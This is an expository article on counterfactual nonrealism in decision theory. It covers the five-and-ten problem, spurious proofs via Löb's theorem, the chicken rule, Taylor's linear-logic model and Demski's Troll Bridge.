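# Counterfactual nonrealism as a response to the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge

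## Why an agent that knows its own code struggles to ask "what if?"

Counterfactual nonrealism is a position in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train." Most accounts of rational choice depend on counterfactuals, because the agent has to compare what each action would lead to, including the actions it rejects. On the nonrealist view, there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Jessica Taylor set out this position in 2020 in response to a difficulty facing agents that know exactly how they work, such as a computer program with access to its own source code. Abram Demski has defended a related theory that counterfactual beliefs are subjective in much the way probabilities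 are. Defenders of either view have to address the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can reason without logical error and still take $5 when $10 is on offer, and a harder problem called Troll Bridge.

### The robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot studies physics and learns that it is a robot with source code "A". It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had when it chose, and the simulation returns X, as expected. Yet the robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. To stay consistent with its earlier self, it wants to say that there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it took Y.

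In that world, A would have to return Y when given the same observations. But a program's output on a given input is fixed by calculation, like the sum of 7 and 5. Since A returns X, a world in which it returns Y is contradictory, and anyone who reasons about it for long enough will derive the contradiction. The robot's question therefore differs from an everyday "what if?" about a missed train, since leaving earlier was logically possible. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had given an output that it does not give.

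The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals is little help to the robot. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson defends the orthodox view, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, that every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true. If it is impossible for A to return Y, then "if A had returned Y, the robot would have become rich" and "if A had returned Y, the robot would have lost everything" are both true, so the robot cannot use them to rank Y against X.

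Taylor's nonrealist keeps only the reasoning the robot did while it was unsure what it would do, and no longer appeals to the impossible world. That reasoning still requires some kind of "if", and the simplest option is the "if" of ordinary logic.

### Material conditionals and Löb's theorem

The material conditional "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. For example, "if 7 is even, then the moon is made of cheese" is true. When an agent cannot yet tell whether it will take the $10, proving "if I take the $10, I get $10" can be informative. But once the agent has proved that it will not take the $10, it can prove "if I take the $10, I get $0" just as easily.

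Proof-based decision theory bases decisions on these conditionals. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "this action implies this utility" and picks the action with the best proved utility. Its logic is usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA can describe its own proofs because numbers can encode proofs (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). So for any sentence P, there is an arithmetical sentence, written □P, meaning "some number encodes a PA proof of P".

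Löb's theorem concerns the relation between P and □P:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the statement seems like a harmless expression of confidence in PA's own methods. The theorem matters for decisions because some sentences about an agent are self-fulfilling, meaning that if the agent found a proof of the sentence, this would cause the agent to make it true. When PA can prove that a sentence is self-fulfilling in this way, it also proves the sentence itself.

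### How the agent comes to take the $5

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that many dollars. It has its own source code and the universe's. Act is the agent's output, and Pay is the amount it receives. One version of the agent goes through a list of candidate payoff pairs, each of the form "Act = 5 → Pay = x, and Act = 10 → Pay = y". It acts on the first pair it proves, taking 5 if x is larger than y and 10 otherwise.

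Let S be the pair "Act = 5 → Pay = 5, and Act = 10 → Pay = 0", and suppose S comes earlier on the list than every pair that favours 10. We can then make the following argument in PA.

1. Act = 5 → Pay = 5. This follows from the universe's code.
2. Act = 5 → not (Act = 10). The agent has only one output.
3. Act = 5 → (Act = 10 → Pay = 0). If the agent takes 5, then "Act = 10" is false, and a material conditional with a false "if" part is true.
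4. Act = 5 → S. This joins lines 1 and 3.
5. □S → Act = 5. If S is provable, the agent stops at S or at an earlier pair, and all of these favour 5.
6. □S → S. This joins lines 4 and 5.
7. S. This follows from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves S, the agent finds the proof, and it takes the $5. No line of the proof contains a mistake. The conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true because the agent does not take the $10, and the agent does not take the $10 because it has proved that conditional. Such a claim is called a spurious counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that further thought will not correct the error, because the agent makes the conditional true by acting on its false impression.

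The argument depends mainly on line 5, which *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, disputes. Even if S has a proof, the agent may first find a proof that favours 10. The post adds that an agent built to wait for S would be odd, and its bad choice unsurprising. The point about order is correct. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) notes that the corresponding steps in his own derivation cannot always be carried out, because they require the agent to know a good deal about its search order. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories for which proof search served as an early formal model.) If the list began instead with the mirror-image pair, "10 gives 10, and 5 gives 0", the same argument would make the agent take the $10, for an equally bad reason. And an agent that looks for short proofs first will get this simple version right, as Demski and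 Garrabrant note, because the proofs of the actual payoffs are very short.

An unlucky search order can also arise by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, built an agent that checks any proof it is given and acts on the proof if it is valid. He then wrote a proof searcher that leads this agent to a payoff of 5 instead of 10 using only valid mathematics. He also observed that placing a long computation in the branch of the universe that pays 10 lengthens the genuine proof, while the spurious proof stays about as short as before because it doesn't need to evaluate that branch. A designer who chose shortest-first search for speed could therefore end up with an agent that takes the $5.

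Uncertainty about their own behaviour, which real agents always have, does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Their other example is an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Turning right now has a positive probability, so the agent can work out what to expect if it does, but it expects what would happen if its circuits were damaged. If it turns left only for that reason, its reasoning has failed.

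Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that only needs a proof that its chosen action reaches some fixed goal is safe, because the "if" part of its conditional is true when it acts. An agent that compares actions must also assign a value to an action it will not take. Even an agent that keeps a fallback option and departs from it only for a provable improvement has to assign a value to the fallback, and a spurious proof can make that value too low.

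The same error can also make the agent overvalue an option it has ruled out, which the wiki entry *5-and-10* calls the heavy ghost problem. The agent reasons that $10 is worth more than $5, so it will never take the $5. "I take the $5" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $5 yields enormous utility. The $5 now looks like the best choice, so the agent takes it.

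### Two repairs

Vladimir Nesov proposed what became known as the chicken rule, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives a proof that it works. The oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so the agent never has to stop its search early. Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks for any action that PA proves it will not take. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks up a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the highest.

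Suppose that PA proved "Act = 10 → Pay = 0" about such an agent. PA also proves "Act = 10 → Pay = 10" from the universe's code. Together these imply that the agent does not take 10, so PA proves that too. The chicken rule then makes the agent take 10, so PA has proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, the spurious conditional has no proof, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10.

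The other repair has no separate check. The agent takes the action with the highest utility that PA can prove, a rule Demski uses in *Troll Bridge*. Soares and Fallenstein implement it in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* by sorting the possible outcomes from best to worst and checking, for each in turn, whether some action provably leads to it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that provably yields 10. If it first found a proof that taking 5 yields 10, it would take 5 and get only 5, so PA would have proved something false. PA does prove that taking 10 yields 10, so the agent takes 10.

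The chicken rule removes spurious proofs by blocking the proofs about the agent's own action that they depend on. Under the best-provable-utility rule, a misleadingly low figure would do no harm even if it were provable, because the correct, higher figure is also provable and the agent uses the highest one. A misleadingly high figure requires a proof that the agent will not take the action, and from such a proof it would follow that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. By the heavy ghost's reasoning, the agent would then take the action and contradict the proof, unless another action also provably led to the best outcome.

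That protection covers only the agent running the rule. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the rule to judge a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves "if Med, then 3", and a search that tries Med before High recommends Med. Taylor's robot is in a similar position when it looks back on its choice, because it can now prove that A does not return Y, which makes every material conditional beginning "if A returns Y" true.

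Both repairs also depend on the oracle. In the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant pointed out that the problem returns if the agent stops at the first proof it finds, and that nobody knew whether it returns if the agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length.

### Is playing chicken the only way?

Benson-Tilsen asked which search orders are safe for a class of simple agents. His agent has finitely many actions and a halting oracle. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The payoff must depend only on the agent's action, and the universe must be transparent, meaning that PA proves the correct payoff conditional for every action.

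Under these conditions, the agent records either an action's true payoff or the first utility on its list for that action. If PA proves any wrong payoff for the action, it also proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every payoff for it, so the agent records the first one it checks. The agent can therefore undervalue an action whose list starts low. Suppose it checks 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so does not take the $10. PA can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the $10.

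The agent can fall into the same trap whenever some action's list starts below a utility that another action might yield. It may then never take the action whose list starts low, however much utility that action would have yielded. Benson-Tilsen concludes that an agent told only the possible actions and outcomes can guarantee the best result only by starting every list at the highest possible utility, or at a symbol that ranks above all numbers. He calls this "playing chicken with the universe", by analogy with Nesov's explicit check, although in practice it is closer to the best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein. Other search orders can succeed in a particular universe, but only by luck.

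The result depends on transparency, which is a strong assumption. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the necessary proofs may not be found in PA when the environment contains other agents searching for proofs about what this one will do. Benson-Tilsen offers his theorem as only "small evidence" that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid the strategy, which he plainly dislikes. The agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the clause that does so. The rule also works poorly for agents that reason with probabilities. In Troll Bridge, even a purely logical agent still makes what looks like the wrong choice under either repair.

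## Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism and what it does for five-and-ten

In Taylor's picture, an agent's life is a single sequence of observations and actions. There is no second sequence in which it acted differently, so there is no fact about what would have happened if it had. The agent has a choice only in the sense that it does not yet know what it will do. In Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), the agent uses this uncertainty to work out what must follow if it takes each action, then picks the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility.

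The "if" here is the material conditional, so the answers are useful only while the agent is still uncertain. Once it knows which action it will take, every conditional about the other action is automatically true.

Demski proposed a test for whether a theory has given up counterfactual facts. A real counterfactual, in his sense, is a claim that can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Suppose a coin has landed heads, and we ask whether the agent would have paid on tails. The material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" is automatically true once the coin lands heads, so it is not a real counterfactual. The probability of paying given tails becomes undefined, so it isn't one either. But if we write the agent as a function A from observations to actions, "A(tails) = pay" can still be true or false after heads, so Demski counted this notation as realist.

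Taylor answered that A(tails) is the output of a fixed program on another input. Anyone with the code can calculate it, so it is an ordinary logical fact. Demski seems to have accepted this answer, which shows how narrow Taylor's denial is. A nonrealist can say what a program does on inputs it never receives, but she denies that there is any fact about what would have followed if the program had given a different output on the same input.

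Demski also doubts that a nonrealist should use material conditionals at all. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting good news and, if the news comes, a 10% chance of doing a happy dance. Conditioning on "if the news comes, I dance" rules out the 45% of cases in which the news comes and the agent stays still. Good news makes up 5 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so its probability falls from 50% to about 9%, and planning to dance looks like a way of preventing good news. Taylor replied that the agent should consider dancing only after it has heard the news, and Demski agreed that this removes the distortion. He still took the case as a sign that the material conditional is the wrong tool. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he treats Taylor's view as a combination of two separate theories. Five-and-ten involves no pending news, so this dispute does not affect it.

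### Choosing from the inside

Taylor had already built a decision theory along these lines, which she called subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what its beliefs imply about each action and picks the one they imply will bring the most reward. It believes that it runs on a computer, C, in the sense that its observations and actions always match C's, but it does not regard itself as identical to a program.

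In five-and-ten, the agent can reason as follows.

1. If I pick the $10, C picks the $10. This follows from the belief that I run on C.
2. If C picks the $10, the $10 bill will be in hand shortly afterwards. This follows from C's control over the bills.
3. So if I pick the $10, I will hold the $10 bill and receive a reward of 10.

The same steps give a reward of 5 for picking the $5, so the agent picks the $10. It didn't have to know which bill C would pick or imagine C breaking its own rules.

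Taylor's agent can also draw conclusions about other computers this way. Suppose a second computer, C′, starts in the same state as C, follows the same rules and receives the same inputs. The agent receives 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. The agent's beliefs imply that C′ will do whatever C does, so it expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. A conventional causal decision theorist would imagine changing C's action while C′'s action stayed the same, and would defect.

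But nothing in the three steps stops the agent from also discovering that C picks the $5. If it does, the first step leads to a contradiction, because picking the $10 implies that C picks the $10, and C does not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can derive "if I pick the $10, I get nothing" as well as the correct conditional. In a note added after publication, Taylor acknowledged that her theory, like proof-based decision theory, has spurious counterfactuals by default, and that the chicken rule can remove them. She has also conceded that this remedy has problems in Troll Bridge.

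### One start, two ways to use it

Taylor later made nonrealism more precise using linear logic, in which a premise is a resource that a proof uses up, whereas in ordinary logic a proof can use the same premise any number of times. In linear logic, "$1 → candy bar" describes a vending machine that exchanges a candy bar for a dollar, so the buyer cannot spend the same dollar on gum.

Her model of five-and-ten begins with a single resource, Start, and two rules:

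> TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5
>
> TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10

The symbol ⊗ means "and", as in having both things at once. The agent tries to prove that it can get from Start to End with as much money as possible. The proof is also a plan of action, and the best one uses TakeTen.

So far the agent has no source code, and the problem is trivial. Taylor therefore adds a program, M, whose output always agrees with what the agent does. TakeFive now also produces a token, ITookFive, and a new rule, MachineFive, lets the agent derive from this token that M returns "Five". TakeTen and MachineTen work the same way. Unlike Start, the tokens and the statements about M are ordinary facts that the agent can reuse freely.

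Each of the two actions uses up Start, so the agent can perform only one. After it takes the $10, nothing remains from which to run TakeFive, and the logic cannot define what "would have happened" if it had taken the $5. Yet someone constructing a proof from Start can use either rule. Taylor interprets the logic as describing the world, which contains one course of events, and the freedom to construct either proof as belonging to the agent's map of the world. The agent can therefore regard both actions as open while believing that its choice will match the output of a particular program.

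This depends on the agent not learning M's output too early. The agent cannot use MachineFive until it has taken the $5, but if M had a fixed time limit, the agent could run M for that long, see the output and do the opposite, which would make the model inconsistent. Taylor therefore sets no limit. She points out that M becomes harder to analyse the longer the agent deliberates, because M is running all that time. This practical difficulty does not guarantee that the agent stays ignorant of M's output, since the Löbian argument in five-and-ten predicts the agent's action without running its program to the end.

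### What removes the bad proof?

In an appendix, Taylor considers an agent that has somehow become sure that M returns "Five". From Start, it can plan to use TakeTen and then MachineTen, which gives the statement that M returns "Ten". This contradicts its belief, so it can derive any payoff from taking the $10, including $1,000,000. An agent that maximises guaranteed utility will then take the $10. Its belief that M returns "Five" was false, so no sound reasoning could have produced it.

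Taylor also describes an agent that uses the same logic but a different choice rule. Both agents can use Start only once, and neither believes in facts about the action it did not take. The second agent is also sure that M returns "Five", but it notices that taking the $10 could lead to the worst possible utility, so it takes the $5, which makes its belief correct. The first agent ends up with $10 and the second with $5 only because their choice rules differ.

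Taylor describes this solution as essentially the one in Benson-Tilsen, which is to play chicken with the universe. *New report* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Benson-Tilsen's paper, describes this strategy as "diagonalizing against potential spurious proofs", which means acting so as to make any such proof wrong.

Demski's complaint about the model started from this point. He asked what linear logic adds if the remedy for spurious counterfactuals is the one already known. He had heard others suggest a more radical approach, in which the restriction to a single use would itself block the circular reasoning, but he doubted that this would help in general. If an agent could use the fact "my program outputs this" only once, it could not apply that fact both to its own action and to a predictor's forecast of that action. Taylor's model avoids this difficulty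 because it treats M's output as an ordinary fact, but for the same reason the single-use restriction cannot stop the agent from reasoning about M.

Taylor replied that five-and-ten is hard even without spurious counterfactuals. She listed advantages of her agent over one using "modal UDT", a version of proof-based decision theory in provability logic. Her agent needs no infinite proof search, handles multi-step decisions better, and can act without knowing its own source code. She also thought that modal UDT gives no clear reason for an agent to search for material conditionals, whereas in her model each rule describes something the agent can do or can learn by doing it.

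Taylor went further in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a 2022 exchange with Chris Leong. Leong had argued that spurious counterfactuals arise only when someone uses the "if" of logic in place of a counterfactual "if". He thought that almost any other formal system would avoid them, and that avoiding them was therefore little reason to favour a system. Taylor answered that her aim had always been a well-defined framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that those choices match the output of a particular machine, rather than a solution to spurious counterfactuals.

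She also explained why standard decision theories struggle with five-and-ten. An evidential decision theorist who is certain of taking the $5 can't calculate an expected value for taking the $10, because the calculation divides by the probability of taking it, which is zero. A causal decision theorist can assign a value, but only by imagining a physically impossible event. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if anything violated the laws of physics. Since nothing ever does, the demon should make no difference to any choice. Yet an agent that evaluates the $10 by imagining a violation of physics also has to imagine the demon destroying the universe.

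Taylor's defence is fair but limited. The model shows that nonrealism is coherent and gives a clear meaning to "both actions are open". But it relies on the choice rule to remove bad proofs, just as her earlier theory relied on the chicken rule.

### Who is to say that the robot chose well?

Taylor was most troubled by an objection about how agents judge one another. Suppose an observer with a faster computer has already run the robot's code and knows that it returns X. For the observer, "if the robot takes Y, it gets rich" and "if the robot takes Y, it gets nothing" are both true. The robot, which is still deciding, may have good reason to accept only one of them. The two therefore judge the same conditional differently, and the observer cannot tell whether X was a good choice. Taylor called this a kind of relativism that makes "global accounting" difficult.

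One commenter replied that there is no serious relativism because the agent that knows more is more right. But the observer's extra knowledge makes material conditionals useless, not more accurate. The observer could instead judge the robot by what it knew when it chose. But an agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious proof also does the best it can by its own conditionals, so this standard would approve of the choice that makes five-and-ten a problem.

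An agent can even disagree with itself in this way. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor forecasts what the agent will do and then flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would pay on heads. Before the flip, Taylor's theory favours committing to pay, which is worth $499,995 on average. After the agent sees heads, paying implies a loss of $10 and refusing implies no loss, so it refuses.

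### Different action, different code

Taylor's rival proposal, policy-dependent source code, avoids both problems by having the agent imagine different code when it imagines taking a different action. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. Source code is one way of implementing a policy, and the same code cannot implement two different policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was A, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, and might have been B. It would then not have read that its code was A. On this account, the robot's original question was mistaken because it changed the action without changing the code.

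The drawback is that an agent's observations no longer depend only on its earlier actions. What the robot reads about its code depends on its whole policy, including what it does after reading. The past would also have to be different. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepts that this chain has to end somewhere, for example in different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics.

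In return, the imagined world contains no contradiction, and agents with different knowledge can discuss what would happen in it. The agent evaluates whole policies, which suits updateless decision theory and removes the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. Taylor also argued that the chicken rule becomes unnecessary. A spurious proof has to show that code A outputs a certain action, but an agent that imagines acting otherwise imagines having different code, so the proof doesn't apply to that case.

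A commenter pointed out that many programs would take Y, and that the proposal doesn't specify which one to imagine. Taylor agreed that the choice is underdetermined, but thought it would not matter in most decision problems. Another commenter suggested using a program exactly like A except for its output in this one situation, and Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea.

Demski thought that the imagined worlds could be consistent and still mislead the agent. Suppose the agent faces five-and-ten repeatedly, with $10 always on the left and $5 on the right, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Such code might be likely only in a very different universe, perhaps one where five-and-ten almost never comes up and going right is more likely to pay $100 than $5. The agent would then go right and collect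 $5.

Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have the same problem in a worse form. If a program that maximises some quantity goes right, there are three possible explanations: going right does maximise the quantity, the program is maximising something else, or it is not a maximiser. An agent that holds its code fixed has to imagine the first, which she found the strangest.

Demski, however, mainly questioned why the imagined world's payoffs should matter to an agent in this one, and was less concerned with how strange that world is. He illustrated this with a series of "exception-selves". The tenth, for instance, has code that goes right once it has played at least ten rounds and gone right in at most a tenth of them. If about one in ten of these selves lives in a world with unusually high rewards, the agent will probably meet one of them by around the tenth. Whenever its share of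 left turns reaches 90%, it is tempted to copy that self and go right, so it never learns to go left more than 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason, since Taylor had not given a full decision procedure.

Taylor conceded that her proposal has much in common with evidential decision theory, because on both views an agent learns from its choice what sort of agent it is. This makes it hard to dismiss Demski's worry that the agent may choose an action because fortunate agents typically take it, even though the action does nothing to make this agent fortunate. By the end of the exchange, Demski found the approach more plausible than at first, but he still expected it to fail for this reason.

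Taylor was a nonrealist until shortly before she wrote *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, where she favoured policy-dependent source code because it dealt with relativism and with the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. Her work on linear logic moved her back towards nonrealism, though not with confidence. She now worried less about global accounting and more about policy-dependent source code needing a collection of deterministic universes, one for each program the agent might have had. The linear logic model does not itself solve the accounting problem, since an observer who knows M's output can still derive any payoff for the action the agent rejected. In a later comment, Taylor endorsed the linear logic model again and said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had first thought.

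## Troll Bridge and why it threatens the nonrealist

In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a river. Taking the bridge is worth 10 if it holds, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which leaves the agent with −10. The results are Sam Eisenstat's. Demski wrote the main introduction, *Troll Bridge*, in 2019, and thinks the troll story came from Benson-Tilsen.

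What counts as a dumb reason depends on the agent. If the agent acts on proofs in PA, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including "crossing pays 10", so the agent would cross whatever the facts were. The payoffs are:

> Pay = 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
>
> Pay = −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
>
> Pay = 0 if the agent does not cross

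Most people who have thought about it believe that PA is consistent, so an onlooker would expect the bridge to hold. But the agent can't prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

### The proof

The agent uses the best-provable-utility rule that solved five-and-ten. It searches payoffs from highest to lowest, and at each payoff it checks crossing before staying. Let B be the sentence "Act = cross → Pay = −10". The following argument can be formalized in PA.

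1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses.
2. PA must also prove that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0. This comes from reading the agent's code. The search never gets below 0, because PA proves that staying pays 0, so only one of these two proofs could have made the agent cross.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing. Both conditionals can hold only if the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not cross.
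4. PA then proves "Act = cross → Pay = 10" as well, since the "if" part is false. The agent's code makes it cross whenever that conditional has a proof. PA can check both of these facts, so it also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
5. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and Pay = −10.
6. □B → B. Lines 1 to 5 derive B from the assumption that PA proves B.
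7. B. This follows from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

The agent finds this proof. Unless PA is inconsistent, it finds no proof that crossing gives a better payoff, so it doesn't cross.

Demski originally laid out the proof by supposing that the agent crosses and then applying Löb's theorem inside that supposition. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem because line 6 does not depend on any supposition. Demski's probabilistic version uses the same order.

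Armstrong also suspected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of what the agent does when its search finds nothing. If it crosses by default, then crossing no longer implies that PA proved anything, and line 2 fails. Demski replied that the troll can treat crossing by default as another dumb reason, although he had not checked that variant in detail. Armstrong then proposed an agent that searches every payoff from highest to lowest, and he expected the proof to fail for it. Demski showed, and Armstrong agreed, that the proof still works, because such an agent always finds that staying provably yields 0 and never needs its default.

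### A sensible refusal with a strange reason

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. Its decision to stay off the bridge is not in itself a mistake, because it acts only on proofs, the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent. But one would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has a proof that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

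Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, had no troll. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 always gives 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it gives 10. PA instead proves that action 1 gives 0, so the agent takes action 2. Eisenstat located the error in the step from the action back to the proof search, which corresponds to line 2 above. The search causes the action, so inferring what the search found from the action is "causally backwards". The inference is logically valid, but it doesn't show what the action would cause. In ordinary causal reasoning, we change an event while leaving its causes alone and trace only its effects. Eisenstat noted that nobody had a good equivalent for logical facts.

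His target was a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that the length of proofs could identify the right counterfactuals. Roughly, if "P implies Q" is much easier to prove than "P implies not Q", then Q is what would happen if P were true. To test this, we can limit the agent in Eisenstat's example to proofs of length at most n. The length of the proof that action 1 does not pay 10 grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 does pay 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. Comparing lengths therefore favours the wrong counterfactual, in which action 1 does not pay 10.

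Demski compares the agent's reasoning to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT picks the action with the highest conditional expectation, meaning the utility the agent expects given that it takes the action. In the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency. Demski came to regard Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he was never satisfied with the original's setup. He says the two cases are similar because proof-based agents and EDT agents both treat an action like an observation,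 adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

### The only worlds in which the agent crosses

Fallenstein had earlier traced a similar failure to the chicken rule. The explanation uses models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary numbers form one model. Other models contain extra "numbers", and in some of these an extra number counts as the code of a proof of something false. PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in every model, so an agent that relies on PA's proofs in effect judges an action by what happens in all the models where it takes that action.

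The chicken rule guarantees that every action has at least one model of PA in which the agent takes it. But if the agent does not actually take the action, it does so only in models where "PA proves that the agent will not take this action" holds, so that the chicken rule makes the agent take it. The agent's "possible worlds" for the untaken action are therefore all worlds where its logic has proved something false. This usually does no harm, because taking the $10 still yields $10 in those worlds, but it matters when the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic works.

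Fallenstein's example was a modified five-and-ten problem. A safe action always brings the middle outcome. A risky action brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it brings the worst. A program that always takes the risky action gets the best outcome. An agent using the best-provable-utility rule, which plays chicken implicitly, proves by Löb's theorem that the risky action leads to the worst outcome, so it takes the safe one.

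Fallenstein pointed out that this failure comes without warning. In a problem where one action is rewarded only if PA is consistent and the other only if PA is inconsistent, the agent can prove nothing useful about either action, and the missing proofs are a sign that it may choose badly. In the modified five-and-ten problem, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the choice counts as optimal by a test Fallenstein had devised for such agents. The proof behind the failure works only against an agent that uses PA. An agent with a stronger theory would escape it, but one could write a matching problem for that theory.

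### An agent that can weigh risks

Demski's probabilistic version of Troll Bridge shows that an EDT agent with a chicken rule still refuses to cross, even though an agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need to prove that the bridge is safe. Such an agent could decide that PA is very probably consistent and take the chance.

This agent is certain of whatever its logic proves and gives probability zero to whatever its logic refutes. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses, and if it gives staying probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are equal. The zero-probability clauses form a chicken rule, which covers cases where a conditional expectation is undefined. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

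Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, since it was certain that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. The agent's logic therefore proves that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

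The size of the loss hardly matters. If an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would have positive expected utility whenever the chance of a safe crossing was more than about one in ten million. But the agent calculates expected utility conditional on crossing, and it has proved that it crosses only through the chicken rule. The agent may think the rule is very unlikely to apply, but the rule still accounts for all of the probability of crossing. The conditional expectation is therefore exactly −0.000001, which is less than the 0 it gets by not crossing, so the agent refuses to cross.

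This failure is much more serious than that in the purely logical version. The agent can take risks, the odds are excellent, and the troll would leave the bridge alone if the agent crossed because crossing looked good. Changing the tie-breaking rule does not help, because the troll can also punish crossing on a tie.

A commenter objected that a realistic agent does not know every consequence of its beliefs. It might cross because it has not yet found the proof, and then crossing would not show that the chicken rule was responsible. The argument fails for such an agent if "provable" means "provable in PA", and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply if it means "found by this agent's limited search". Demski answered that a version of the theorem, which he credited to Andrew Critch, covers bounded searches, and that the argument holds with some further assumptions. He did not work these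 out in the exchange, so the result is less secure for limited agents than for ideal ones.

### Learning by crossing

The troll can count a random crossing as dumb, since the agent did not cross because it was a good idea. Occasional random crossings therefore may not let the agent learn that the bridge can hold. Demski argues that random exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. An agent could take any action to which it gives probability zero, take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, or occasionally pick an action at random. All three methods are meant to stop the agent from holding baseless beliefs about actions it never takes.

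For the exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by exploring or when PA is inconsistent. The Löbian argument changes little. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway, then either it is exploring or PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent can prove this.

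The result is stranger still for an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is sound. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, except when it explores.

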